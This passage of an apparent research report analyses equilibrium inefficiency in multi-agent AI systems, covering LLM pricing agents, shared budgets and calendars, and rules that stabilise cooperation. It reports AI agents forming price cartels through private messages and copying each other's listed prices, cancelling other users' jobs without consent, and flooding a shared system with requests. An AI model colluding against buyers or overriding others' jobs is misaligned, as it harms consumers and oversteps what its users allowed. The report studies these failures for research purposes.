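The auction can destroy value when users value the link differently. An agent too small to affect the price buys capacity until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. If every agent does this, the last unit is worth the same to all of them, and the total value is as high as it can be. An agent with a large share holds back, because a higher bid raises the price of everything it buys. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, write the equilibrium condition for any agent that wins a share. On a link with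 a capacity of 1, it is

U′(d) · (1 − d) = p,

where d is the agent's share, U′(d) is the value of a little more capacity, and p is the price, which equals the total of the bids. The factor 1 − d measures how much the agent holds back.

Suppose the whole link is worth 2 to Ana but only 1 to Ben. Total value is highest, at 2, when Ana gets all of it. If Ana's share is d, her agent's equilibrium condition is 2(1 − d) = p. Ben's share is 1 − d, so his agent's condition is d = p. Both conditions hold when d = 2/3, so Ana gets two-thirds of the link and Ben gets one-third. The total value is then 5/3, a sixth less than the maximum.

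The worst case has one large bidder and many tiny ones. Suppose the whole link is worth 1 to the large user, and each unit is worth half as much to the others. The tiny bidders push the price up to 1/2, and the large one stops when 1 − d = 1/2, which leaves it with half the link. Its half creates 1/2 of value and the other half creates 1/4, for a total of 3/4 instead of 1. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the loss never exceeds a quarter of the best possible total, for any number of users, as long as more capacity always helps each user and never brings increasing returns. In this report's notation, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. The same bound holds when agents bid on many links or need several resources at once.

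The theorem's measure of loss excludes payments, which only change hands, so it doesn't capture the difference between netting 0.5 and netting 0.9. Yao and colleagues present the gap between their bidders' payoffs and the best joint payoff as an instance of this loss, but the loss is zero when both users value the link at 2. Their advice to the agents also wouldn't help where there is a loss. If Ana's and Ben's agents cut their bids by the same factor, the shares don't change and the missing sixth is not recovered.

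An auction designer who wants to avoid the loss could use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which agents report their full valuations and each pays for the harm its presence does to the others. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) compares this mechanism with the proportional rule. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is efficient in theory, but it needs each agent's full valuation, while the proportional rule needs only one number from each agent.

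### Two firms that choose quantities

Agents can do more harm by selling less than by bidding less. In the model that Augustin Cournot published in 1838, firms simultaneously choose how much to produce, and the total determines the price. With two firms, no costs and a price of 1 − Q, where Q is combined output, firm 1's profit is q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), so its best response is q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's best response has the same form, and both firms are playing best responses only when each produces 1/3.

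The table compares this equilibrium with two alternatives. The buyers' surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they paid, is Q²/2 here.

| | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms collude | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Price equals cost | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

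Moving from the equilibrium to collusion is a Pareto improvement for the firms, since each earns 1/8 instead of 1/9. Together they gain 1/36, while the buyers lose 7/72, three and a half times as much. The buyers pay more for what they buy and go without units that they valued above the cost of making them. The total falls because the firms don't make those units, whereas in the auction it stayed at 2.

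The price of anarchy is 9/8 whether one counts only the firms or everyone, but the two optima lie on opposite sides of the equilibrium output of 2/3. A total output of 1/2 is best for the firms, while 1 is best for everyone combined. A report that agents "moved closer to the social optimum" could therefore mean that they served the public better or that they formed a cartel.

Yao and colleagues also had agents play this game, with payoffs scaled so that the equilibrium quantity was 5 and the agents' joint optimum was 3.75. Two agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers forced one of them up to 5.625, the other went back to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut its quantity to 2.5. Cooperation weakened near the end, as one would expect if the agents were selfish and cooperated only for the sake of later rounds. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5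 in round 9, and in the last round an agent chose 5.25, an exact best response.

Agents that valued the good about equally kept choosing similar quantities. When the researchers widened the difference in valuations, the agents switched abruptly to best responses.

### Pricing programs that nobody told to cooperate

Economists have worried about automated cartels since before language models could set prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. The program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the result.

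The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied competed on price instead of quantity, and a firm that undercut its rival gained only some of the customers. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Their final prices were somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the one-shot equilibrium. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

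Language models don't need such a long learning period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent was told its cost but not how demand worked, and it could read its own notes and the record of the last 100 rounds. The prompts told the agents to seek the highest long-run profit but, unlike the advice in the auction, didn't suggest cooperating or retaliating.

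Fish and colleagues tested two wordings of the agents' instructions, running each 21 times. One repeated that profit was important, and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the equilibrium, but the first led to higher ones, with total profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, those agents set substantially higher prices. The data date from the winter of 2023–24, but a later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

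### A Cournot market and a listings board

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) also used GPT-4 agents, but these chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs instead of setting prices. GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in all three runs against a program that always played its equilibrium strategy, and in all three runs against a program that played the best response to the previous round.

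GPT-4 agents behaved differently when they competed against each other. In nine runs of 300 rounds, they sometimes produced only half the equilibrium quantity. Average prices over the last 50 rounds ranged from about 110% to more than 180% of the equilibrium price, and prices at times passed 200%.

The size of these increases partly reflects the market that Deshpande and Jacobson chose. Buyers in that market spend the same total amount at any price, so when the firms collectively produce less, they save costs and lose no revenue. No finite price maximises their joint profit. In the market with price 1 − Q, full collusion raises the price by only half.

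With five firms of different sizes, average prices were 12% to 32% above the equilibrium price. The four largest firms held back production. The smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its equilibrium quantity and earned over twice its equilibrium profit, because it sold at the high price and its own output did little to lower that price.

Current models can collude faster when they can talk to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had identical wholesale costs and each aimed to maximise its own profits. When the researchers gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication,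 the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

The agreements on minimum prices are hard to explain as anything but collusion. The price matching is more ambiguous, because firms with identical products and costs also charge identical prices under full competition. Anthropic calls the matching collusion but gives no price levels or profits to compare with those expected under competition.

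### Equilibrium or failure to optimise

A firm may keep its price high because it expects its rivals to answer a cut with cuts of their own, in which case high prices can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The firm may also keep its price high because it has never noticed that undercutting would be more profitable. Buyers pay the same in both cases, but in the second a better pricing agent would undercut, and prices would fall.

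In the market with price 1 − Q, a firm that cheats on the collusive agreement does best to produce 3/8, which raises its profit for that round by 1/64. If the rival then goes back to the equilibrium quantity, the cheating firm earns 1/72 less in each later round than it did under the agreement. Two such rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable. To tell whether a cartel enforces its prices, one therefore has to know what would happen after a deviation, and the usual price data include few deviations or none.

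Calvano and colleagues give an example of misleading outcomes. In a 2008 study of Q-learners in a Cournot market, programs with no memory of past actions restricted output even more than programs with memory. A program without memory can't punish a deviation, so the restriction was probably a failure to learn.

Deshpande and Jacobson offer two arguments that their agents were being strategic, but neither is conclusive. The first is that the agents invested close to the best amount while producing far too little. However, full investment was the best choice almost whatever the others did, so it was easier to get right than production. The second is that, from every observed state, two best-responding firms would have reached the equilibrium in about three steps. This assumes that a firm can calculate its best response, but the agents didn't know the demand formula. The agents' success against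 simpler opponents counts against plain incompetence, though a steady opponent is also easier to learn from than another agent that is still experimenting.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test directly for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round, and comparing what happens next with the undisturbed original. Both markets use the same random draws. The response is the share of the cut that a rival matches, so if both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has a response of 1. Even a firm that cares only about current profit would match about 0.3 to 0.4 of a cut, so enforcement requires a larger response than that, and the cut must also lose money overall.

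Tran and Yu trained two sets of small models that show why prices alone can't answer the question. They trained one set against a rival that copied the agent's last price, and the other against a rival that kept undercutting. They then paired each agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the gain from the price cut as a share of one round's profit at the one-shot equilibrium.

| Trained against | Price | Profit compared with equilibrium | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
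|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that copies prices | Twice the cost | 1.50 times | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that undercuts | Twice the cost | 1.49 times | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The first agent had learned not to cut its price. It had never met a rival that cut first, and it had not learned how to respond to one. It kept its price high against a copy of itself because it had failed to optimise. The second agent matched its rival's price cuts, so a rival that cut by 10% lost money. Even this cartel was fragile, because cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. The pair was therefore not in an exact equilibrium, and only four of nine training runs produced agents that enforced their prices at all.

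Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices without training, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a best-responding firm would have matched only 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't clearly above the equilibrium level. These sessions were shorter than the 300 rounds that Fish and colleagues used in their main experiment, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end.

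Many of the other models seemed to react to the numbers in their prompts. Multiplying every amount of money by ten should not change the relative price at any equilibrium, but the relative price changed in six of seven tests of open-weight models. Tran and Yu also cast doubt on one of Fish and colleagues' arguments, which relied on an agent's price tending to follow its rival's previous price. They found the same pattern when they told a model to care only about the current round, which gives it no reason to punish its rival.

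Researchers have given the older evidence on Q-learning similar scrutiny. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in Calvano and colleagues' market. They confirmed that undercutting for one round is unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then froze each program and calculated the best possible plan against it, allowing for repeated deviations. That plan raised profits by 17.5% on average, and both programs were already playing a best response in only one pair.

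The apparent punishment was also indiscriminate, since rivals cut their prices after a forced price increase much as they did after a forced decrease. When the researchers paired frozen programs with strangers from other runs, the programs kept only a fifth of their original price premium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither program tries the deviations that would be profitable.

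Calvano and colleagues reported that about half their sessions reached an equilibrium along the path that play took, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that check as covering only one-step deviations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds a one-round punishment and a gradual return to high prices in the sessions that do reach equilibrium. Some pairs may therefore enforce their prices, but most pairs in the larger audit were not in equilibrium.

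Whether the GPT-4 agents would gain by deviating is still unknown, because neither Tran and Yu nor the original studies forced a deviation and measured the result. The same is true of Anthropic's agents. Their agreement on a minimum price shows intent, but finding out whether they would respond to a breach would require making one of them break the agreement.

### What raises and lowers prices

If agents keep prices high because they fear later punishment, agents that care only about the present should charge the equilibrium price. Keppo, Li and colleagues found this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Two agents told to value only current profit charged the equilibrium price, while two patient agents charged 22% more. A patient agent facing an impatient one ended up charging 10% above equilibrium. This fits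 the repeated-game explanation, though it doesn't test whether the patient agents would have carried out a threat.

Adding sellers eventually lowered prices, which were 36% above the equilibrium with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Giving one of two agents less data about its rival's past prices cut the premium from 22% to 7%. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one hardly changed the premium, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested a four-firm market with models from four developers and found that using different models does not in itself reduce collusion, and that a single participant could determine how high prices went.

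Deshpande and Jacobson tried a more direct remedy in their five-firm market. They replaced the agents of the two largest firms, which had 60% of the market, with programs that chose the best response to the other firms' quantities in the previous round. The remaining GPT-4 agents moved towards their equilibrium quantities, and prices fell almost to the equilibrium level. A regulator would have trouble enforcing this rule in a real market, where nobody knows the exact best response. But the remedy doesn't require knowing why prices were high, and it works by moving the firms back to a Nash equilibrium that they would all prefer to avoid.

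## Separate agents or one coordinator for shared budgets and calendars

Agents that share a budget or a calendar can waste it without anyone gaining, much as the agents on the crowded road wasted time. One remedy is to replace them with a coordinator, a single agent that acts for all the users. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured how much difference this makes, testing up to five current models in each of four settings, with 77 scenarios in all. In every scenario, the users wanted more of some resource than was available.

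They compared three main arrangements. A coordinator received every user's request. In a team with messages, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could write to one another. In a silent team, each user also had a separate agent, but the agents could not exchange messages. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in three of the settings.

| Setting | Score | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team with messages | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team with messages |
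|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of AI tokens | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Four developers share test machines before a software release | Value of the code changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking | How often the final order honours one user's special request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

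Silent teams did far worse on the token budget, reaching 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. They also rarely honoured the special request.

The researchers chose the values of the jobs and code changes, and the agents saw only the deadlines and consequences that users mentioned. But using other values that kept the same order of priority hardly changed which arrangement won. On the token budget, the coordinator beat the team with messages in all 22 usable scenarios with Opus 5, and in 18 to 22 of the 25 with each of the other models.

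In the fourth setting, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and an agent must move a routine appointment to fit each of them in. A case succeeds if the urgent patient gets a slot in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. The facts that make a patient urgent come in one call or over several, sometimes from a relative who reaches a different agent.

| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: team with messages | Several calls: coordinator | Several calls: team with messages |
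|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

Messages didn't help much here. Silent teams did at least as well for every model except Terra, possibly because all the agents could read shared patient notes. The gaps may also be somewhat too large, because the researchers selected clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time, to make sure a single agent could handle the task.

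The researchers plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running it once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

### Agents that do nothing

These gaps would count as equilibrium inefficiency if each agent were doing the best it could for its own user, given what the others did. One of the token-budget scenarios shows why that is unlikely. Four users have jobs that start automatically in the evening and are due at nine the next morning.

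| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 | 72 million | Evidence for an executive review on Monday, so every gap matters |
| Viktor | 10 | 54 million | Needed for a paper, but the later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 | 72 million | Routine checks, so drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | 2 | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

The jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. If no agent intervenes, the jobs together use 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours, with most jobs about a third finished. This helps explain why silent teams scored so badly.

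Doing nothing is not a best response. Nadia's jobs run on 40 workers, one per job. If the other agents are idle, her agent could move all 40 workers onto ten jobs. Each would run about four times as fast and finish in under four hours, before the budget runs out, and the other users would lose nothing. But many agents never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with Sol.

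A drop like this could be an equilibrium if acting noticeably reduced the gain to an agent's own user. Suppose any one agent can sort out the budget for everyone, but doing so reduces its own user's gain by a tenth. This is a volunteer's dilemma. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, the chance that none of the other agents acts must equal 1/10, so (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.1, where p is each agent's probability of acting and n is the number of agents. With four agents, p is 54%. With sixteen, it is 14%. But here the agents had no limit on their token use, and changing a job took one simulated minute. Acting would have reduced their users' gains by almost nothing, so an idle agent was letting its own user down.

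### Agents that cancel others' jobs

Any agent could cancel any job on the cluster, and for a selfish agent this could well be a best response. If the others stayed idle, Nadia's agent could finish all 40 of her jobs by cancelling everyone else's. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped another user's job without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. (Sonnet 5 judged whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.)

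Episodes with such cancellations usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, whereas selfish actions in a prisoner's dilemma lower the total payoff. The researchers did not test whether the cancellations caused the higher scores, but a budget this tight requires somebody to stop some jobs.

The users' interests also conflicted less than the totals suggest. Omar and Rosa had said that other jobs could take priority over theirs. If their agents had acted on that, the remaining jobs would have needed 126 million tokens, and the budget would have covered all of Nadia's and five of Viktor's. The agents could have produced a sensible plan largely by following their users' instructions.

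### Unbooked patients and unread messages

In the clinic, leaving an urgent patient without a slot is usually bad for the agent's own caller. Competition between urgent patients doesn't force agents to do this, at least in the scenario that Paliskara and colleagues print in full. That scenario has six urgent patients and six routine appointments that agents can move. Under the clinic's written procedure, agents were supposed to move them.

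Opus 5 agents often booked the patient for a later day instead. Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer an alternative such as the waiting list or self-care advice. Missing information explains only part of this. When the facts arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team missed a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. In 57% of cases, the last agent to handle the patient had all the facts at the time. For Sonnet 5, at least one agent had all the facts in only 47% of such cases, so missing information mattered more.

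Most of the failures disappeared when the agents were given three more instructions: to try for a same-day slot before sending an urgent patient elsewhere, to act on facts heard from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 teams and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5 teams, above the coordinators' 84% and 74%. The coordinators did not get these instructions, so the result doesn't show that teams would beat a coordinator with the same guidance. But the instructions changed neither the payoffs nor the available actions, which suggests that the agents had been missing good options.

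Shared food orders failed for a different reason. In one scenario, a diner with coeliac disease asks the group not to spend its limited budget on an expensive gluten-free meal for him, because two side dishes are enough. Across the scenarios, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. An agent could place the order while a message was still waiting to be read.

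The researchers reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The request then survived in 73% of the Opus 5 reruns and 62% of the Sonnet 5 reruns, compared with 46% and 30% when they changed nothing. Even ordering agents that had seen the request honoured it in the final order only 56% to 68% of the time. Some of those agents may have put their own users first. The score can't show whether they did, because it covers only one user's request and not how well everyone else ate.

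### A release queue where interests conflict

An inefficient equilibrium is most plausible in the release setting. In the hardest scenario, four code changes need 130 minutes on one test machine, but only 105 minutes remain before the deadline. The best plan releases three changes and drops the least valuable one. Since the queue is first come, first served, the owner of the least valuable change gains if their agent joins the queue early, even if a more valuable change then misses the release.

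The researchers tried several remedies in this scenario:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team with messages | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no further guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team in which every agent knows the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| The same, with an instruction that the last in the order must stand down | 83% | 95% |
| Coordinator, without the order of priority | 79% | 79% |

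The two rows with a stated order are based on only four or five episodes per model, so the differences between them may be noise. But stating an order did clearly help, even though it didn't change the agents' incentives. The owner of the last change would still have gained if its agent had ignored the order, as a purely self-interested agent would have done.

These agents were not purely self-interested, however. Their notes included instructions to release the most valuable set of changes and let the least critical one slip, but the agents did not agree on which change was least critical. Without a stated order, teams released changes in the right order for only 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator.

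Anthropic reports a case that looks more like a true conflict of interest. Agents with no other way to coordinate had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with automated requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. An agent that asked less often while the others kept flooding it would probably have lost its turns, so this could be a bad equilibrium, though Anthropic didn't test that.

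### How much of the gap is equilibrium inefficiency

Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the team's score on the token budget at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. The lead helped both when it alone could change jobs and when it only gave advice. When told to rank jobs by value, teams with a lead beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight users, but not sixteen. This comparison is also uneven, because the leads were told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

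The advisory lead is the more informative version, because it left every agent free to act as before. Its success fits the view that nobody had taken charge of setting priorities. Incentives may still have mattered, because the other agents had instructions to accept the lead's decisions, and that instruction can change what an agent is trying to achieve.

Teams can also do worse than a single agent when their members have no conflict of interest. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a project manager and eight programmers, all Claude agents, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it was impossible to do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for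 the team's program than for a single agent's. For two older models, the gaps were about 1 and 5 points.

The researchers traced much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The link was weaker on a second task, recommending news articles. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give every agent a written safety specification.

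Agents that share a goal can also fail to pool what they know. Anthropic split the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents that then discussed it and voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

The evidence suggests that ordinary mistakes and poor communication cause much of the gap in *Worse Together*, and that conflicting incentives matter most in the release queue. Nobody can yet quantify either effect. The scenarios don't fully specify the users' payoffs, such as how much Nadia would mind if her agent cancelled Rosa's jobs. In the clinic scenario, it isn't clear whom each agent represents, because the prompt describes it as a booking desk employed by the clinic.

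The researchers also did not test for profitable deviations, which would require replaying an episode with the other agents' strategies fixed and changing what one agent does, as Tran and Yu did with price cuts. The existing mitigations mostly changed the instructions or rules for the whole team.

### What users give up with a coordinator

A coordinator can raise the group's total and still leave a particular user worse off. In the two-car game, a coordinator that maximises the total sends one car along the beachfront, and that passenger gets 2 instead of 3. If it gives Ben's payoff even slightly more weight than Ana's, Ana gets the 2, and she no longer has an agent that puts her first.

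Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe a coordinator's task as choosing the action a that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

subject to rules about authority and privacy. Here Uᵢ(a) is what user i gets and wᵢ is that user's priority. Somebody else has to set the priorities, and a user with a low one may get nothing. One of the instructions that Paliskara and colleagues gave their team leads called a zero allocation "a normal, defensible outcome". That may be right for the group, but Rosa might want someone to argue her case.

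A coordinator also sees more than any one user's agent needs to. In the food orders, it could read every diner's notes, including those on health. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models as shared assistants, with simulated users who sometimes lied about what they were allowed to see. Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Sol kept a privacy score of 99.9 but scored only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. Conflicting requests also made the models worse at carrying out instructions, with Sol's accuracy falling from 94% to 87%. These results show risks of using a coordinator, but they don't show that separate agents are safer, because separate agents can leak information too.

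The scripted users in Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios were candid about how urgent their jobs were, but real users might not be. A coordinator that ranks jobs by what users say about them rewards exaggeration. Rosa would have had a better chance of getting her jobs run if she hadn't mentioned that Friday was fine. Every user has the same incentive and writes a request without seeing the others', so the users are playing a simultaneous game themselves. If they all claim their jobs are urgent, the coordinator can no longer tell whose to run first.

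## Added rules that make a better outcome stable

Ana and Ben can keep separate agents and still avoid mutual defection if new rules make cooperation each agent's best response. Tewolde and colleagues compared four kinds of rule: repeated play with one partner, play with changing partners whose records are visible, a mediator that can act for both agents, and a contract with payments. Under these rules, the agents can still choose the same actions as before, and no money comes in from outside.

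The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which they counted as two models because they ran it with and without extended reasoning. In most of the tests, every combination of models played each game three times. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points, left out the games' names and asked for a probability for each action. There were four games:

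- Ana and Ben's prisoner's dilemma.
- A traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5.
- A public goods game in which three players share a pot that grows by half.
- A trust game in which an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a manager decides whether to share the returns. Keeping the returns is dominant for the manager, so the investor does best to hold back, and each gets 4 instead of 10.

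Without added rules, the five newer models almost always defected in all four games. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, though in the public goods game it kept its points about 80% of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues left out non-binding messages, sequential moves and shared signals, because agents still gain by defecting under all three.

### Repetition

Suppose that after each round of Ana and Ben's game there is a probability δ of another. Both agents follow a "grim trigger" strategy: they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect in every later round. The expected number of rounds from any point is 1/(1 − δ), so for Ana's agent

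- continued cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ);
- defecting now is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which is 3 in this round and 1 in each later one.

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good as defection when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues used δ = 0.8, which makes cooperation worth 10 and defection worth 7.

The threat is credible because, once either agent has defected, each expects the other to defect and does best by defecting too. Game theorists call an equilibrium "subgame perfect" if the players' strategies are best responses to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches.

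The uncertain ending is essential. If both agents knew that round ten was the last, they would defect in it. Nothing they did in round nine could then affect round ten, so they would defect in round nine too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

In the main experiment, the agents saw only the last three rounds. A defection then leads to at least three rounds of punishment, with an expected loss of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95, which is still more than the gain of 1.

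Repetition can support many other outcomes. According to the folk theorem, if further rounds are likely enough, almost any feasible average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In this game, that minimum is 1. The agents could therefore settle on a pattern where Ana's always cooperates and Ben's defects in two rounds out of five. Ana would average 1.2 and Ben 2.4, and Ana's agent would accept this because the alternative is an average of 1.

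### Reputation

If partners change every round, Ana's agent may never get to punish Ben's. Later partners can punish Ben's agent instead if they see what it has done.

But a record of Ben's rounds alone can mislead. Suppose Carl's agent exploited a cooperative partner on Monday. On Tuesday it cooperates with Ben's agent, which defects to punish it for that. The record now shows Ben's agent defecting against a cooperator. If Ana's agent punishes Ben's for defecting, agents will learn not to punish, and exploiting others will become safe. A longer record that includes what Carl's agent did on Monday shows that Ben's agent had a good reason to defect.

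Under a rule that uses the longer record, every agent starts in good standing and permanently loses it by defecting against a partner in good standing. Two agents in good standing cooperate, and any other pair defects. Ben's agent keeps its standing under this rule because Carl's had already lost its own.

Tewolde and colleagues tested both kinds of record, dropping older rounds from each. They prove that cooperation can be subgame perfect with the longer record if that record covers every earlier round. For the shorter record, or any record that drops older rounds, they show only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that an agent would prefer not to carry out.

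### Mediation

A mediator is a program that acts for any agent that delegates to it, according to a plan that everyone can read in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating becomes a third action:

| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects | Ben's agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
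| Ana's agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Ana's agent delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both agents delegate, each user gets 2. An agent that switched alone would get its user 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Delegating is also never worse than any other action, whatever the other agent does.

This works because the mediator defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If it cooperated instead, delegating would be another way of cooperating, and each agent would again do better to defect.

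### Contracts

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose any agent that defects must pay 2 to the other user:

| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Ana's agent defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each user now gets 2 if their own agent cooperates and 1 if it defects, whatever the other agent does, so cooperation is strictly dominant. Any payment above 1 would also make it dominant. In equilibrium both agents cooperate and nobody pays.

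In the experiments, the agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of, and a random draw settled ties. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

### What the theorem guarantees

In their main theorem, Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium and some other combination of actions gives every player more, each kind of rule creates a subgame perfect equilibrium with those higher payoffs. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round and a record that goes back to the start, and for reputation that record must be the longer kind. In the proof, the agents follow the better plan until someone departs from it, then go back to the old equilibrium.

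The theorem's condition must hold for every player, so the theorem does not cover splitting up in the two-car game, which gives one passenger 2 instead of 3.

The theorem also doesn't rule out the bad equilibria. Two agents that always defect, never delegate and never sign are still playing best responses to each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each rule lowers the price of stability from 2 to 1 but leaves the price of anarchy at 2, so the agents must still reach the good equilibrium. A contract makes this easier than the other rules do. Once both agents have signed, cooperation is the only equilibrium, so the remaining risk is that they don't sign.

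### How well each rule worked

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% means that everyone cooperates fully. The last column shows the average after simulated selection, which is explained below.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | All four games | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
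| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, short record | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, long record | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Theory does not predict these differences, because full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every rule. Three runs per match-up are too few to say much about any one pair of models, but the gap between reputation and contracts is large.

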